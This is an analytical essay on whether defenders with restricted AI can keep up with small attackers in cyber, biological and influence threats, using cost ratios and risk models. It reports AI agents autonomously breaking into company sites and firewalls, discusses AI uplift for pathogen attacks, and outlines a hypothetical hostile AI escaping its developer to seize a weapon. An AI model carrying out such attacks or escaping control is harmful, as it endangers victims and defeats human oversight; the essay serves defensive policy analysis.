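# Whether restricted defensive AI is enough against small attackers in cyber, biological and influence threats

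## The question, the attackers and the defender

Restricted defensive AI is artificial intelligence that people use to protect software, public health or public debate under limits on how capable it is, what it may do without human approval, or what the law lets its operator do. Attackers don't have to accept these limits. A lone criminal can download a model whose developer has published its parameters, train away its refusals and run it where nobody else can monitor it. Defenders, such as software companies, health agencies and large online platforms, usually have far more money, computing power and expertise, and they can call the police. Whether that advantage makes up for the limits is an open question in AI security policy. The answer affects which models developers should publish and how tightly they should restrict the models that defenders use.

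The best documented case is one person breaking into web servers. In late September 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker used fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions to direct AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions on its own) at e-commerce websites. According to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'*, Snorre Fagerland of NorForge, who found the agents' control software exposed on the internet, counted attempts on more than 1,200 sites and break-ins at more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours of probing and cost about $50 in AI fees, and the whole campaign cost roughly $5,000. At one large company the agents found no weakness in the public site, so they searched for related machines, found a control panel and worked out a flaw that let them run commands on the server. The victims included the tractor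 maker Deere, which could outspend such a campaign many times over. Another victim, SharkNinja, said its affected site held only product support information, so whether the richer side lost depends on what counts as a loss.

In the hypothetical biological case, one person tries to grow and release a pathogen with an AI system as tutor. In an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, would bet against an attack happening as soon as such attacks become widely possible. But he sees a serious risk that, among millions of people over a few years, someone will carry out an attack with casualties potentially in the millions. The relevant measure is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that is due to AI help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in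 which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. It also notes that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still obstacles for a novice. A health agency has far more resources than this attacker, but if its defence fails, it may not get a second chance.

The remaining case is a small influence operation, in which one person runs thousands of fake accounts to shift what a population believes. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google found a contractor building a platform to manage over 100,000 accounts, with virtual phones and automated agents behind thousands of invented personas. Nobody has identified the client or shown that the contractor worked alone. The companies that host the accounts can see the login records and delete accounts by the thousand,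 but they may act too late or delete real people's accounts as well.

### The attacker and the resource gap

A small actor is an individual or small group without a state's money, staff, laboratories or legal protection. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts cyber attackers into nation-states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders, and notes that criminal groups can be sizable, often operate from countries that protect them, and sometimes consist of state hackers working on the side. The definition excludes criminal groups like these but includes a teenager with downloaded tools and a disgruntled employee acting alone, who may have little skill but already has a password.

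The definition depends on what attackers lack, however much they manage to do. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within six weeks. They got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. They could not compile custom exploits or fix failed ones, and AI wrote most of their tools. Amazon's analysts judged that the same operation would previously have taken a significantly larger and more skilled team.

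Unrestricted AI is AI that an attacker runs without effective safeguards. The clearest example is an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public so that anyone can run and alter it, with its refusals removed. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can use such models entirely offline, beyond any oversight. This is already partly happening. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that Google's investigators found an attack system, exploit_agent, that drew on several language models, some of them running on the operator's own computers. But the $50 hacker appears to have used Anthropic's Claude Code alongside the Chinese model DeepSeek, and the firewall intruders relied on at least two commercial services. When a service's safeguards fail to stop a task, its AI is unrestricted for that task. The provider can still notice the account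 and close it, which nobody can do to a model on a private machine, so these incidents are only a partial test of unrestricted AI.

The resource gap is the defenders' advantage over a small actor in money, computing power, expertise, access and legal authority. Few organizations could have done for themselves what Google did in May 2026, when its analysts used this advantage to catch a criminal group preparing a large operation around a previously unknown flaw that AI had helped to find. Google warned the affected company and the police and disrupted the operation before it did damage, according to CityNews' *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026).

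That last point is the main difficulty with the concept. *The dual use gap*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay on who "us" is when people say that AI will defend us, points out that a leading AI company can hire incident responders and build its own monitoring, while a three-person startup or the lone maintainer of a free software package cannot. Lohn also observes that the defender and the target are often different parties, since one firm may supply a victim's antivirus software and another may absorb floods of hostile traffic. The gap therefore describes defenders as a group, and it protects a particular hospital or startup only if someone extends the defenders' advantage to it.

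### Three kinds of restriction on the defender

The defender may have a weaker model than the attacker, because a developer holds back its strongest system or because purchasing rules delay each new version. How much this hurts the defender depends on whether the two models find the same openings. Lohn imagines a superior defensive agent that finds and closes a million openings and an inferior attacking agent that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a very large pool, one of the thousand may be missing from the million, and the attacker gets in. If the superior agent finds everything the inferior one finds and more, the attacker has no way in. But if the attacker has the superior model in this second case, it finds some openings that the defender's model will miss no matter how many copies the defender runs. Paying for more copies can make up for a weaker model in the random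 case, but not in this one.

The defender may instead have a strong model but fewer permissions. These limits take different forms and cost different things:

- Refusals cost the defender particular tasks. A company that wants to know whether an intruder could break into its own server has to make much the same request as the intruder would.
- Vetted access means that a developer offers certain products only to organizations it has checked. The cost is coverage, since small defenders may fail the check or never apply.
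- Human approval costs time. Staff may need a manager's consent to stop a suspicious process, wipe a compromised device or change a spam filter's threshold. Exploit_agent's operator had no such step: the software wrote its attacks and launched them without anyone signing off.

The law would limit a law-abiding defender even if it had the best model and every permission. Lohn notes that companies and individuals have very little legal room to use offensive techniques, even against somebody who is attacking them. In biology, the law also limits what defenders can learn. Measuring how much AI helps people make a weapon could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often test harmless stand-in tasks instead. Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason the size of the threat remains so uncertain. For influence operations, free-speech law restricts what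 a government may order a platform to remove.

The need for reliability also slows defenders, but it is separate from the restrictions on their AI. A security update must not crash the machines it protects. An update from the security firm CrowdStrike did so in 2024, grounding flights. An attacker whose tool crashes just tries another target. A hospital would have to test updates carefully even if its AI had no restrictions, so counting that delay as an effect of restrictions overstates what lifting them could achieve.

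### The offense-defense balance as a cost ratio

The contest between the two sides is usually called the offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war between states. An essay from the blog The Course Correct, cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, defines it as the ratio of the cost of conducting an attack to the cost of protecting against it. A ratio above one favors defense. The attacker, target and goal must be specified, because the ratio can change with them even when technology stays the same. The essay illustrates this with three invented countries. To take half of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland must spend three times what Nationplace spends on stopping it, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the ratio drops to 1:1 because the defenders have to spread a small population thin. Against the exposed coast of Stateground, Countryland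 spends half of what the defender does, so the ratio is 1:2.

A ratio of costs does not yet say who wins, because the two sides have different budgets. Suppose the attacker has a budget A and the defender a budget D. The attacker can afford A/x attacks and the defender can prevent D/y of them, so the defender keeps up when

D/A ≥ y/x.

The formula means that the resource gap must be at least as large as the attacker's cost advantage. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on malicious patches, which are repairs offered to a software project that secretly contain a new flaw. In that research, attacking costs a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defenses detect only around 62% of the attacks. By the formula, a defender needs $5 million to counter $5,000 of malicious patches. A large software company and a volunteer maintainer face the same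 ratio, but only the company can afford that sum.

The formula is crude because it assumes that each attack needs its own response. One repair may block every later attack on the same flaw, or a million owners may each have to install it. The inputs are also poor. Lohn mentions published cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by six orders of magnitude.

Comparing costs also leaves out motive. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell, prefers to compare each side's benefits minus its costs. Her example, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the program by less than three months, but both sides valued what was at stake far above what they spent. So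 an unfavorable cost ratio may not deter an attacker who badly wants the result, though it can still exhaust the funds of a small actor without a state's budget.

Some of the complications in The Course Correct don't apply to small actors. Two rival states may each strike first, so there are two balances to weigh against each other, but the essay names lone-wolf bioterrorism as a case where the attacker and defender are fixed. Its warning about side effects still applies. In its example, Countryland builds walls that improve its position against Nationplace, but the same walls would keep Stateground's biological weapons from spreading back to Stateground, which makes using them more attractive. The firewall intruders are a modest real counterpart, because they moved on to softer networks when they met hardened ones. A ratio measured at the hardened networks would have looked excellent, but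 it would have left out the 600 devices the intruders did reach.

The question "Does AI favor offense?" has no single answer. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the same AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another. Lohn found even cybersecurity alone too varied and did not reach an overall verdict after collecting nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one. The answer also depends on how success is defined. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked one another's machines while guarding their own. The difference between the two roles was no longer statistically significant once a defense counted only if it kept the service running.

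Each combination of attacker, target and goal has its own ratio, but general conclusions are still possible because many targets share the same obstacle. Programs that update themselves can be treated as one group, and programs that nobody maintains as another. It is therefore enough to split a domain where the answer differs between its parts.

### A procedure for each domain

Five steps turn the definitions into a judgment.

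1. State the tolerable loss. A sufficient defense keeps expected and worst-case losses below a level that somebody has named in advance. A hundred break-ins at product support sites and one engineered epidemic cannot share a threshold, and a threshold chosen afterwards tends to excuse whatever happened.

2. Test whether resources buy protection. If the defender's budget doubles, how many fewer attacks succeed? The answer can change with the level of spending, as in a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes. The best result for the defender is saturation, where defenders have covered nearly every opening an attacker could find and further attacking effort gains little. The test also has to ask whether the defender will in fact spend the money.

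3. Find the slowest defensive step. The exposure window is the time between an attacker being able to use a weakness and the defense against it being in place. In August 2026 attackers hit hundreds of organizations through two flaws in PaperCut print servers, in a campaign that began four days after the flaws became public, TechRadar reports. If AI writes a repair in an hour and the customer installs it two weeks later, a faster AI would save at most an hour.

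4. Subtract the cost of the restrictions. The right comparison is between the restricted defender and the same defender without the restrictions. An approval that takes a day matters a great deal if everything else takes minutes, and hardly at all if it runs alongside a month of testing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that cautious and law-abiding defenders can lose to reckless attackers despite greater resources, and this step is where that argument has to show its size.

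5. Judge. Compare the losses that remain with the threshold from the first step, for the worst case as well as the average. If the result differs between parts of a domain, give each part its own verdict, since an average over well-kept and abandoned software describes neither.

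## Deciding how many successful attacks are tolerable

A defense that stops 99 of every 100 attacks may be more than a software company needs and far too little for a health agency. The difference comes from how many attacks there are and how much damage each successful one does, so a threshold for tolerable losses has to account for both.

### Counting repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. On average the defender will suffer np successful attacks. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

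1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the defense stops 99% of attempts, so the chance p that an attempt succeeds is 1%. A thousand attempts to break into company networks then give about ten break-ins, and the chance of no break-ins is about 1 in 23,000. The companies can tolerate this if each break-in takes a few days to repair. Ten attempts to release a pathogen at the same p give only 0.1 successes on average, a hundredth as many, but the chance of at least one success is 9.6%. If a success means an epidemic with millions of deaths, hardly anyone would accept that risk.

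| Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

The last row comes from solving the formula for p. To keep the total risk below R over n attempts, p can be at most 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n), which is close to R/n when R is small. Holding 100 pathogen attempts to a total risk of 1% requires a p of about 1 in 10,000. The defense has to stop 99.99% of attempts instead of 99%, letting through only a hundredth as many. If the number of attempts doubles, the permissible p roughly halves, so a defender whose block rate stays the same faces a growing total risk as attackers multiply.

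AI may increase the number of attempted attacks, n, as well as the chance that each succeeds, p. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the number of biological attempts from the number of people who could engineer a virus and the small share of them who would try in a given year. His baseline is about 89,000 capable people, rising to about 981,000 if AI systems could coach users through laboratory work and attack planning. The share who try may rise too, because someone who expects a 20% chance of success after three months is more likely to start than someone who expects 1% after a year. For the same reason, making an attack harder should reduce the number of people who attempt it.

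Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% with such AI coaching and no new safeguards. If the formula counts years instead of attempts, the ten-year risk rises from 1.5% to 9.6%. But his 90% range for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, and at 13% the ten-year risk would be 75%. The median estimates from six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. All these estimates rely on judgment, because no terrorist is known to have used an infectious pathogen successfully.

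Attempts also come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and he expects that publicity about a new virus could likewise inspire several bioterrorists at once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% with five attempts and 14% with fifteen. A defender who plans for the average year will be underprepared during a wave.

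### Whether the attacker needs to succeed only once

A common slogan in security is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call this the "many-to-one" problem and think it explains why offense has often won.

The slogan that an attacker needs to succeed only once holds for a long series of attempts, but not for a single attempt. To steal data or release a pathogen, an attacker has to complete a chain of steps, and the defender needs to stop only one of them. If there are five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of passing each, the whole attempt has about a 3% chance of success (0.5^5). The defender's advantage shrinks if the attacker can keep trying. After 22 independent attempts at these odds, the chance of at least one success passes 50%.

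So the slogan holds where attackers can retry easily and safely. The hacker who sent AI agents against e-commerce websites could retry as often as he wanted, but someone who needs months of laboratory work for each attempt, and whom the police may arrest after the first, can make very few attempts.

Small improvements at each step compound quickly. If AI help raises the chance of passing each of the five steps from 50% to 70%, the chance that the whole attempt succeeds rises from 3% to 17%. An AI that made one step certain and left the others at 50% would raise it only to 6%. The essay *Leaky Pipelines* describes the same effect for multi-step processes in general.

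There is some evidence that multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives sensible estimates. Righetti takes four operational challenges that a lone bioterrorist faces outside the laboratory and assigns each a 30% failure rate, a figure engineers use for people doing new and complex tasks. Multiplying the four success rates gives an overall rate of about 25%. In a database of terrorist attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological agent obtained one, or 21%. The comparison is rough, because such databases tend to miss failed attempts and because obtaining an agent is a different task from the one he modeled.

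The multiplication is also valid only if attackers who pass one step are no more likely than others to pass the next. In practice, a skilled attacker tends to be good at all of them. Suppose half of the attackers pass each step 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. The average is still 50% per step, but the skilled half complete all five steps 59% of the time and the unskilled half almost never do. Overall, 30% of attempts succeed, while a defender who tested each step separately and multiplied the averages would expect 3%.

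### Strong attackers and numerous weak ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, build these differences between attackers into a model of biological attacks. They want to know whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or from the few actors with a lot. The model makes three assumptions:

- An attack consists of N independent steps, and the attacker has to pass all of them.
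- The chance of passing a step depends on the actor's "power" and follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest actors and close to one for the strongest, with a steep rise in between.
- Power follows a power law across the population, which means that weak actors are extremely common and strong ones extremely rare.

Suppose an attack takes N steps, f(x) is the number of actors with power x, and s(x) is their chance of passing each step. The number of successful attacks by those actors is then proportional to f(x) · s(x)^N. There are more weak actors, but strong ones are more likely to pass each step, and that advantage matters more as N grows. Sandberg and Nelson find that the perpetrator of a biological attack would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly come to account for more of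 the successful attacks than strong ones.

An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 1,000 weak actors each pass each step 20% of the time, one strong actor passes each step 90% of the time, and everyone tries once. With five steps, the weak actors together produce 0.32 successes on average and the strong actor produces 0.59. With four steps the figures are 1.6 and 0.66, and with three they are 8 and 0.73. An AI system that did two of the five steps for the attackers would make a weak actor the likely culprit and raise the total number of successes almost tenfold.

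Steps are rarely equally hard, and in the model the hardest one limits attackers most. If a weak actor passes each of four steps 90% of the time and the fifth only once in a thousand tries, the whole attempt succeeds 0.066% of the time. Perfect help with the four easy steps would raise that only to 0.1%. How much an AI system's biological knowledge matters therefore depends on whether it helps with the hardest step. A defender with a limited budget should keep that step hard and look for ways attackers could skip it.

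Other writers disagree about which attackers to worry about. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to numerous, poorly resourced actors. It argues that past bioterrorism was rare and weak mainly because the technology was out of reach, and that AI could change this. Nelson has since argued the other side with Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. In a passage quoted in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they criticize AI companies for concentrating on a lone "virus terrorist" while neglecting states and terrorist groups. The risk-chain model fits both views, because they differ mostly on how many hard steps AI has removed or soon will.

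The model's main finding is less reassuring about small actors than it sounds, because it compares them with states and other powerful actors. If the total risk is large, even a small share of it may be more than a society is willing to tolerate.

### Recoverable losses and rare, very large ones

A loss is recoverable if the defender can repair the damage and face the next attack about as strong as before. A company can restore a website from backups, but deaths in an epidemic are permanent. When losses are recoverable and similar in size, the average loss is a good guide, and the company can set its threshold as an amount of money lost per year.

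The average is a poor guide when a few events cause most of the damage. *Single big jump principle* (2011) explains this with a game in which a player takes ten steps of random length, all in the same direction. For some distributions of step length, the longest step makes up nearly the whole distance. Losses that behave this way are called heavy-tailed.

Deaths from terrorism seem to be heavy-tailed. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites research on chemical and biological attacks in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about a third as likely. If that pattern holds for larger attacks, each tenfold increase in size contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the one before. Most expected deaths would then come from attacks larger than any on record, so an average over past attacks would be far too low. The paper extends the curve to attacks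 that kill more than five billion people but calls this extrapolation naive. That is fair, because no terrorist on record has successfully used an infectious pathogen, and the deaths from an outbreak depend on how it spreads.

A threshold needs a limit on the worst case as well as on the average. Righetti calculates that AI coaching in laboratory work and planning would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. He values these at about $100 billion, the level that counts as severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. Nearly every year would bring no deaths from this cause, but a very rare one might bring 2.5 million, his central estimate for an epidemic that takes hold. A health agency that judged its defenses by the last ten years would probably see no deaths and wrongly conclude that the defenses were perfect.

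The worst case is harder to see when failures happen together. If a thousand companies each face one attack a year, and each attack has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, there will usually be between four and sixteen break-ins a year. Suppose instead that the companies all rely on the same security product, which stops every attack in 99 years out of 100 and none in the other. The average is still ten break-ins a year, but in the bad year all thousand companies need help at once, and there may not be enough specialists to provide it.

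Shared failures are therefore worse than independent ones when losses are recoverable, but better when a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. If their defenses failed independently, the thousand companies would be almost certain to suffer at least one break-in each year. With the shared product, the chance is only 1%. So whether defenders should all use the same AI system depends partly on what kind of loss they are trying to avoid.

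Shared weaknesses also undermine layered defenses. Barten and Martin favor the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect layers protect against an attack because their holes don't line up. Two layers that each independently stop 99% of attacks let through only 1 in 10,000, which would meet the target for 100 pathogen attempts. But if one attack in a thousand exploits a weakness that both layers have, at least one in a thousand gets through, which is ten times the target rate. Two defensive tools built on the same AI model may well share such a weakness, and adding a third tool of the same kind would not remove it.

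### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers the extreme case in which almost any successful attack is too many. He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could try to keep it secret, but other physicists would rediscover it. Governments could try to ban glass, metal and batteries, but these are everywhere. Sooner or later some people would destroy cities, out of hatred, for extortion or to see what would happen.

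Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He thinks the present world is vulnerable because states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and human motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly, so the threat of punishment does not deter them.

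He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. In a world of eight billion people, that would be at least 8,000 people. If each of them tried once to destroy a city with an easily built bomb, a defense that stopped 99.9% of attempts would still fail to save at least eight cities.

How easy an attack must be to make the world vulnerable depends on how much damage it does, as two of Bostrom's examples show. In the first, a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. The danger from well-funded terrorists would grow, but most cities would probably survive. In the second, a similar team also needs a year, but it produces a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. Bostrom expects that civilization would then probably be destroyed within a few years. The attackers need the same skill and effort in both examples,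 but each success does far more damage in the second, so a defense that is adequate in the first could be inadequate in the second.

Reducing the number of people who want to devastate civilization would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would lower the risk from technologies that enable such attacks by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might be a single attacker or several thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders, halving changes the outcome in only 5% to 10% of cases.

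The general remedy Bostrom considers for this kind of vulnerability is preventive policing strong enough to intercept almost everyone who starts preparing an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI passes suspicious footage to officers. Most democracies' current laws would forbid such a system, however much money the defenders had. So in a vulnerable world, the defenders' greater resources might help little unless the law changed too. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of this surveillance, but he stresses that he isn't dismissing them.

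Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has not yet seen data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive with guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy.

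Hanson's first objection has force for frequent harms such as hacking, where a trend should be visible. It is weaker for a first engineered epidemic. The probability of thirty years without a catastrophe would be only 4% if the yearly risk were 10%, but 74% if it were 1%. Thirty years without a catastrophe would therefore be good evidence against a 10% risk but almost none against a 1% risk, which is still high enough to matter. His second objection is harder to answer, because permanent surveillance of everyone would certainly do harm, while the catastrophe it would prevent might never happen.

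### When failure in one domain is enough

Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" states that if offense can win in one domain, and winning there is sufficient for takeover, then the whole defense fails. They consider a hostile AI capable of taking over the world and a defensive AI of similar ability that has to obey its owners and the law. For example, the hostile AI might escape from its developer, persuade someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fire the weapon and threaten to do so again. Even excellent defenses against disinformation would not help at that point.

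The argument is valid and matters in practice. If the chance of a fatal failure is 0.1% in each of two domains and 10% in a third, the chance of at least one is 10.2%. Eliminating the risk in the first two would reduce that only to 10%, so money spent on them is nearly wasted until the third improves.

But the theorem applies only to domains where a sufficient victory exists, and most domains don't seem to have one for small actors. Barten and Martin rate cybersecurity as moderately favorable to offense, in a table they describe as speculative, but breaking into a hundred online shops does not come close to defeating society. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, a 2015 study that modeled how global risks trigger one another, found cyberattacks relatively likely but unlikely to trigger other risks. The study long predates AI agents that can attack hundreds of companies in one campaign,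 so it is only weak support. Barten wrote in the discussion below the essay that there is no consensus on whether offense or defense would win.

Biology is the clearest exception. Barten and Martin mention an extremely deadly bioweapon as a plausible case of a single capability that is enough. The other domains may have exceptions too. An attack that shuts down hospital equipment can kill people before anyone restores the system. A false story about a company can be corrected over the following months, but one that spreads the night before a close election may change the result, and nobody will rerun the vote. An attack in one domain can also help an attack in another. An intruder who altered a DNA manufacturer's customer records would cause a repairable software problem, but might also get past the hardest step in a biological attack.

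For ordinary software, a reasonable threshold is a yearly cost that owners can absorb, together with a limit on how many systems fail at once. For influence operations, the threshold should depend on whether there is time to correct a false belief before people act on it. For engineered epidemics, the threshold has to be a limit on the chance of even one. Suppose a society set that limit at 1% per decade, or about 0.1% a year. By Righetti's central estimates, the risk from lone attackers was already slightly above the limit without AI coaching, and would be about ten times the limit with it.

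## Checking whether more resources buy more protection

Doubling a defender's budget may prevent most of the remaining attacks or almost none of them, depending on how many of the possible openings the defender already covers and whether money can speed up the slowest step of the defense.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study what happens when the attacker and the defender both spend more. They argue that the ratio of attack costs to defense costs need not stay fixed. If $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, it doesn't follow that $6 million just overcomes $2 million. An attacker can march through any gap in a border wall, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice a wall along half of it. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the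 cost, and Germany's invasion plan took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France would plausibly have done better.

Their model of cyberattacks works the same way. A system has N flaws, and each unit of effort uncovers one until none are left. The two sides search independently, and the attacker can use only flaws the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable ones. With ten flaws and equal effort, one discovery each gives the attacker 0.9 usable flaws on average, five each give 2.5, nine each give 0.9 again, and ten each give none. Growing investment therefore favors the attacker at first and the defender later, as both sides get close to finding every flaw.

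Garfinkel and Dafoe show that four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern:

- The defender can block an opening by covering it fully.
- With enough money, the defender can cover every opening.
- With less money, there is likely to be an opening that the attacker covers much better than the defender.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at one opening, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

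Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose an interceptor hits its target 90% of the time and a warship fires two at each incoming missile. If the attacker fires 100 missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides multiply their arsenals by a hundred, a hundred get through. The ship can't keep adding interceptors, because they would get in one another's way, so growth on both sides keeps favoring the attacker.

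Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and pathogen attacks to later work. An influence operator who replaces every account a platform deletes seems closer to the missile case than to the software case, because deleting one account does not block the next. If so, more spending on both sides might never come to favor the platform.

### A worked model of searching for flaws

Real searchers often find the same flaw twice, so a slightly different model is more useful for software. Suppose a program has B equally findable flaws, and each search turns up one of them at random. A single search misses a particular flaw with probability 1 − 1/B. After D searches, the defender has still missed it with probability (1 − 1/B)^D, which is close to e^(−D/B). By the same reasoning, an attacker who makes A searches finds it with probability 1 − e^(−A/B). If the two sides search independently and the defender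 repairs everything it finds in time, the attacker's usable finds are, on average,

B(1 − e^(−A/B))e^(−D/B).

In the table below, the defender always makes twenty times as many searches as the attacker.

| Attacker's searches | Defender's searches | Usable finds if there are 1,000 flaws | Usable finds if there are 1,000,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 18 | 50 |
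| 250 | 5,000 | 1.5 | 249 |

With 1,000 flaws, increasing both sides' budgets helps the attacker until the defender makes about as many searches as there are flaws, and then helps the defender. With a million flaws, the same budgets fall far short of that point. Even 5,000 searches remove only 0.5% of the flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds.

The formula also gives the budget a defender needs. If A is much smaller than B, keeping usable finds below a tolerable number T takes about

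D = B × ln(A/T)

searches. With 1,000 flaws and a tolerance of one usable find, a defender needs about 1,600 searches against an attacker who makes 5, and about 3,900 against one who makes 50. The attacker's budget has grown tenfold and the defender's has to grow less than two and a half times. A stricter threshold is also affordable, since cutting the tolerance from one find to a hundredth of one adds about 4,600 searches. But every figure is proportional to B. With a million flaws, the 3,900 searches become 3.9 million.

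A large resource advantage gives a defender a lot of protection if it can find nearly all the flaws, but almost none otherwise. When there are many flaws, a small attacker needs only a few searches to find one the defender missed.

### What the model leaves out

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that software keeps gaining new flaws because vendors keep changing their code, and even repairs can introduce them. If programmers add 50 flaws a month and the defender removes a tenth of the existing ones each month, the total settles at about 500. Removing a fifth each month would halve that total but never bring it to zero.

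AI may speed up both processes. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when somebody deals with it. If AI quadruples the rates at which flaws appear, attackers strike and defenders respond, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, but it grows substantially if the defenders don't use AI. A restriction that stops defenders from keeping pace would therefore do lasting harm, because the backlog would settle at a higher level.

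Some flaws are also harder to find than others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 flaws are as easy to find as before, and each of the other 100 is a hundred times harder. After 5,000 searches, the defender has missed only about 6 of the easy flaws but 95 of the hard ones. This hardly matters against a small attacker with similar tools, who would also struggle to find the hard flaws and would still get only about 1.6 usable finds from 250 searches. But if the attacker's AI finds the hard flaws as easily as the rest, the attacker gets about 22.

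How much protection a defender gains from spending more therefore depends heavily on whether its models find the same flaws as the attacker's. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that more overlap between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender, and they suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. *QuiLL* (2025) supports this suggestion, since several older language models largely recognized the same known flaws.

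Later experiments found less overlap. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of models and supporting software on one company's production code, whose flaws were not yet public, and together they found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best combination found 60.4% of these in two runs, and another 14.3% (about 38 flaws) were each found by only one model. A defender who relied on the best combination alone would have missed about 105 flaws. But the 38 flaws were spread over all the models, so a defender who ran all but one model would leave few for an attacker who used the last.

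A rich defender should therefore try different models before running the same one repeatedly. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could rediscover 95 known flaws that AI had originally found. Four passes with the strongest model found 65 for $128, while twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 for $66. A small attacker can also afford several cheap models, but it can't be sure which ones the defender has already used.

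Using a variety of models doesn't help if the attacker has a better model than any of the defender's. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery (2026)* tested whether other models could find six flaws associated with Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, when told which file to search for each one. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws is a very small sample, and Mythos may have had better tools or a larger search budget. Still, the result is a reason to get the strongest models to defenders first, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to do.

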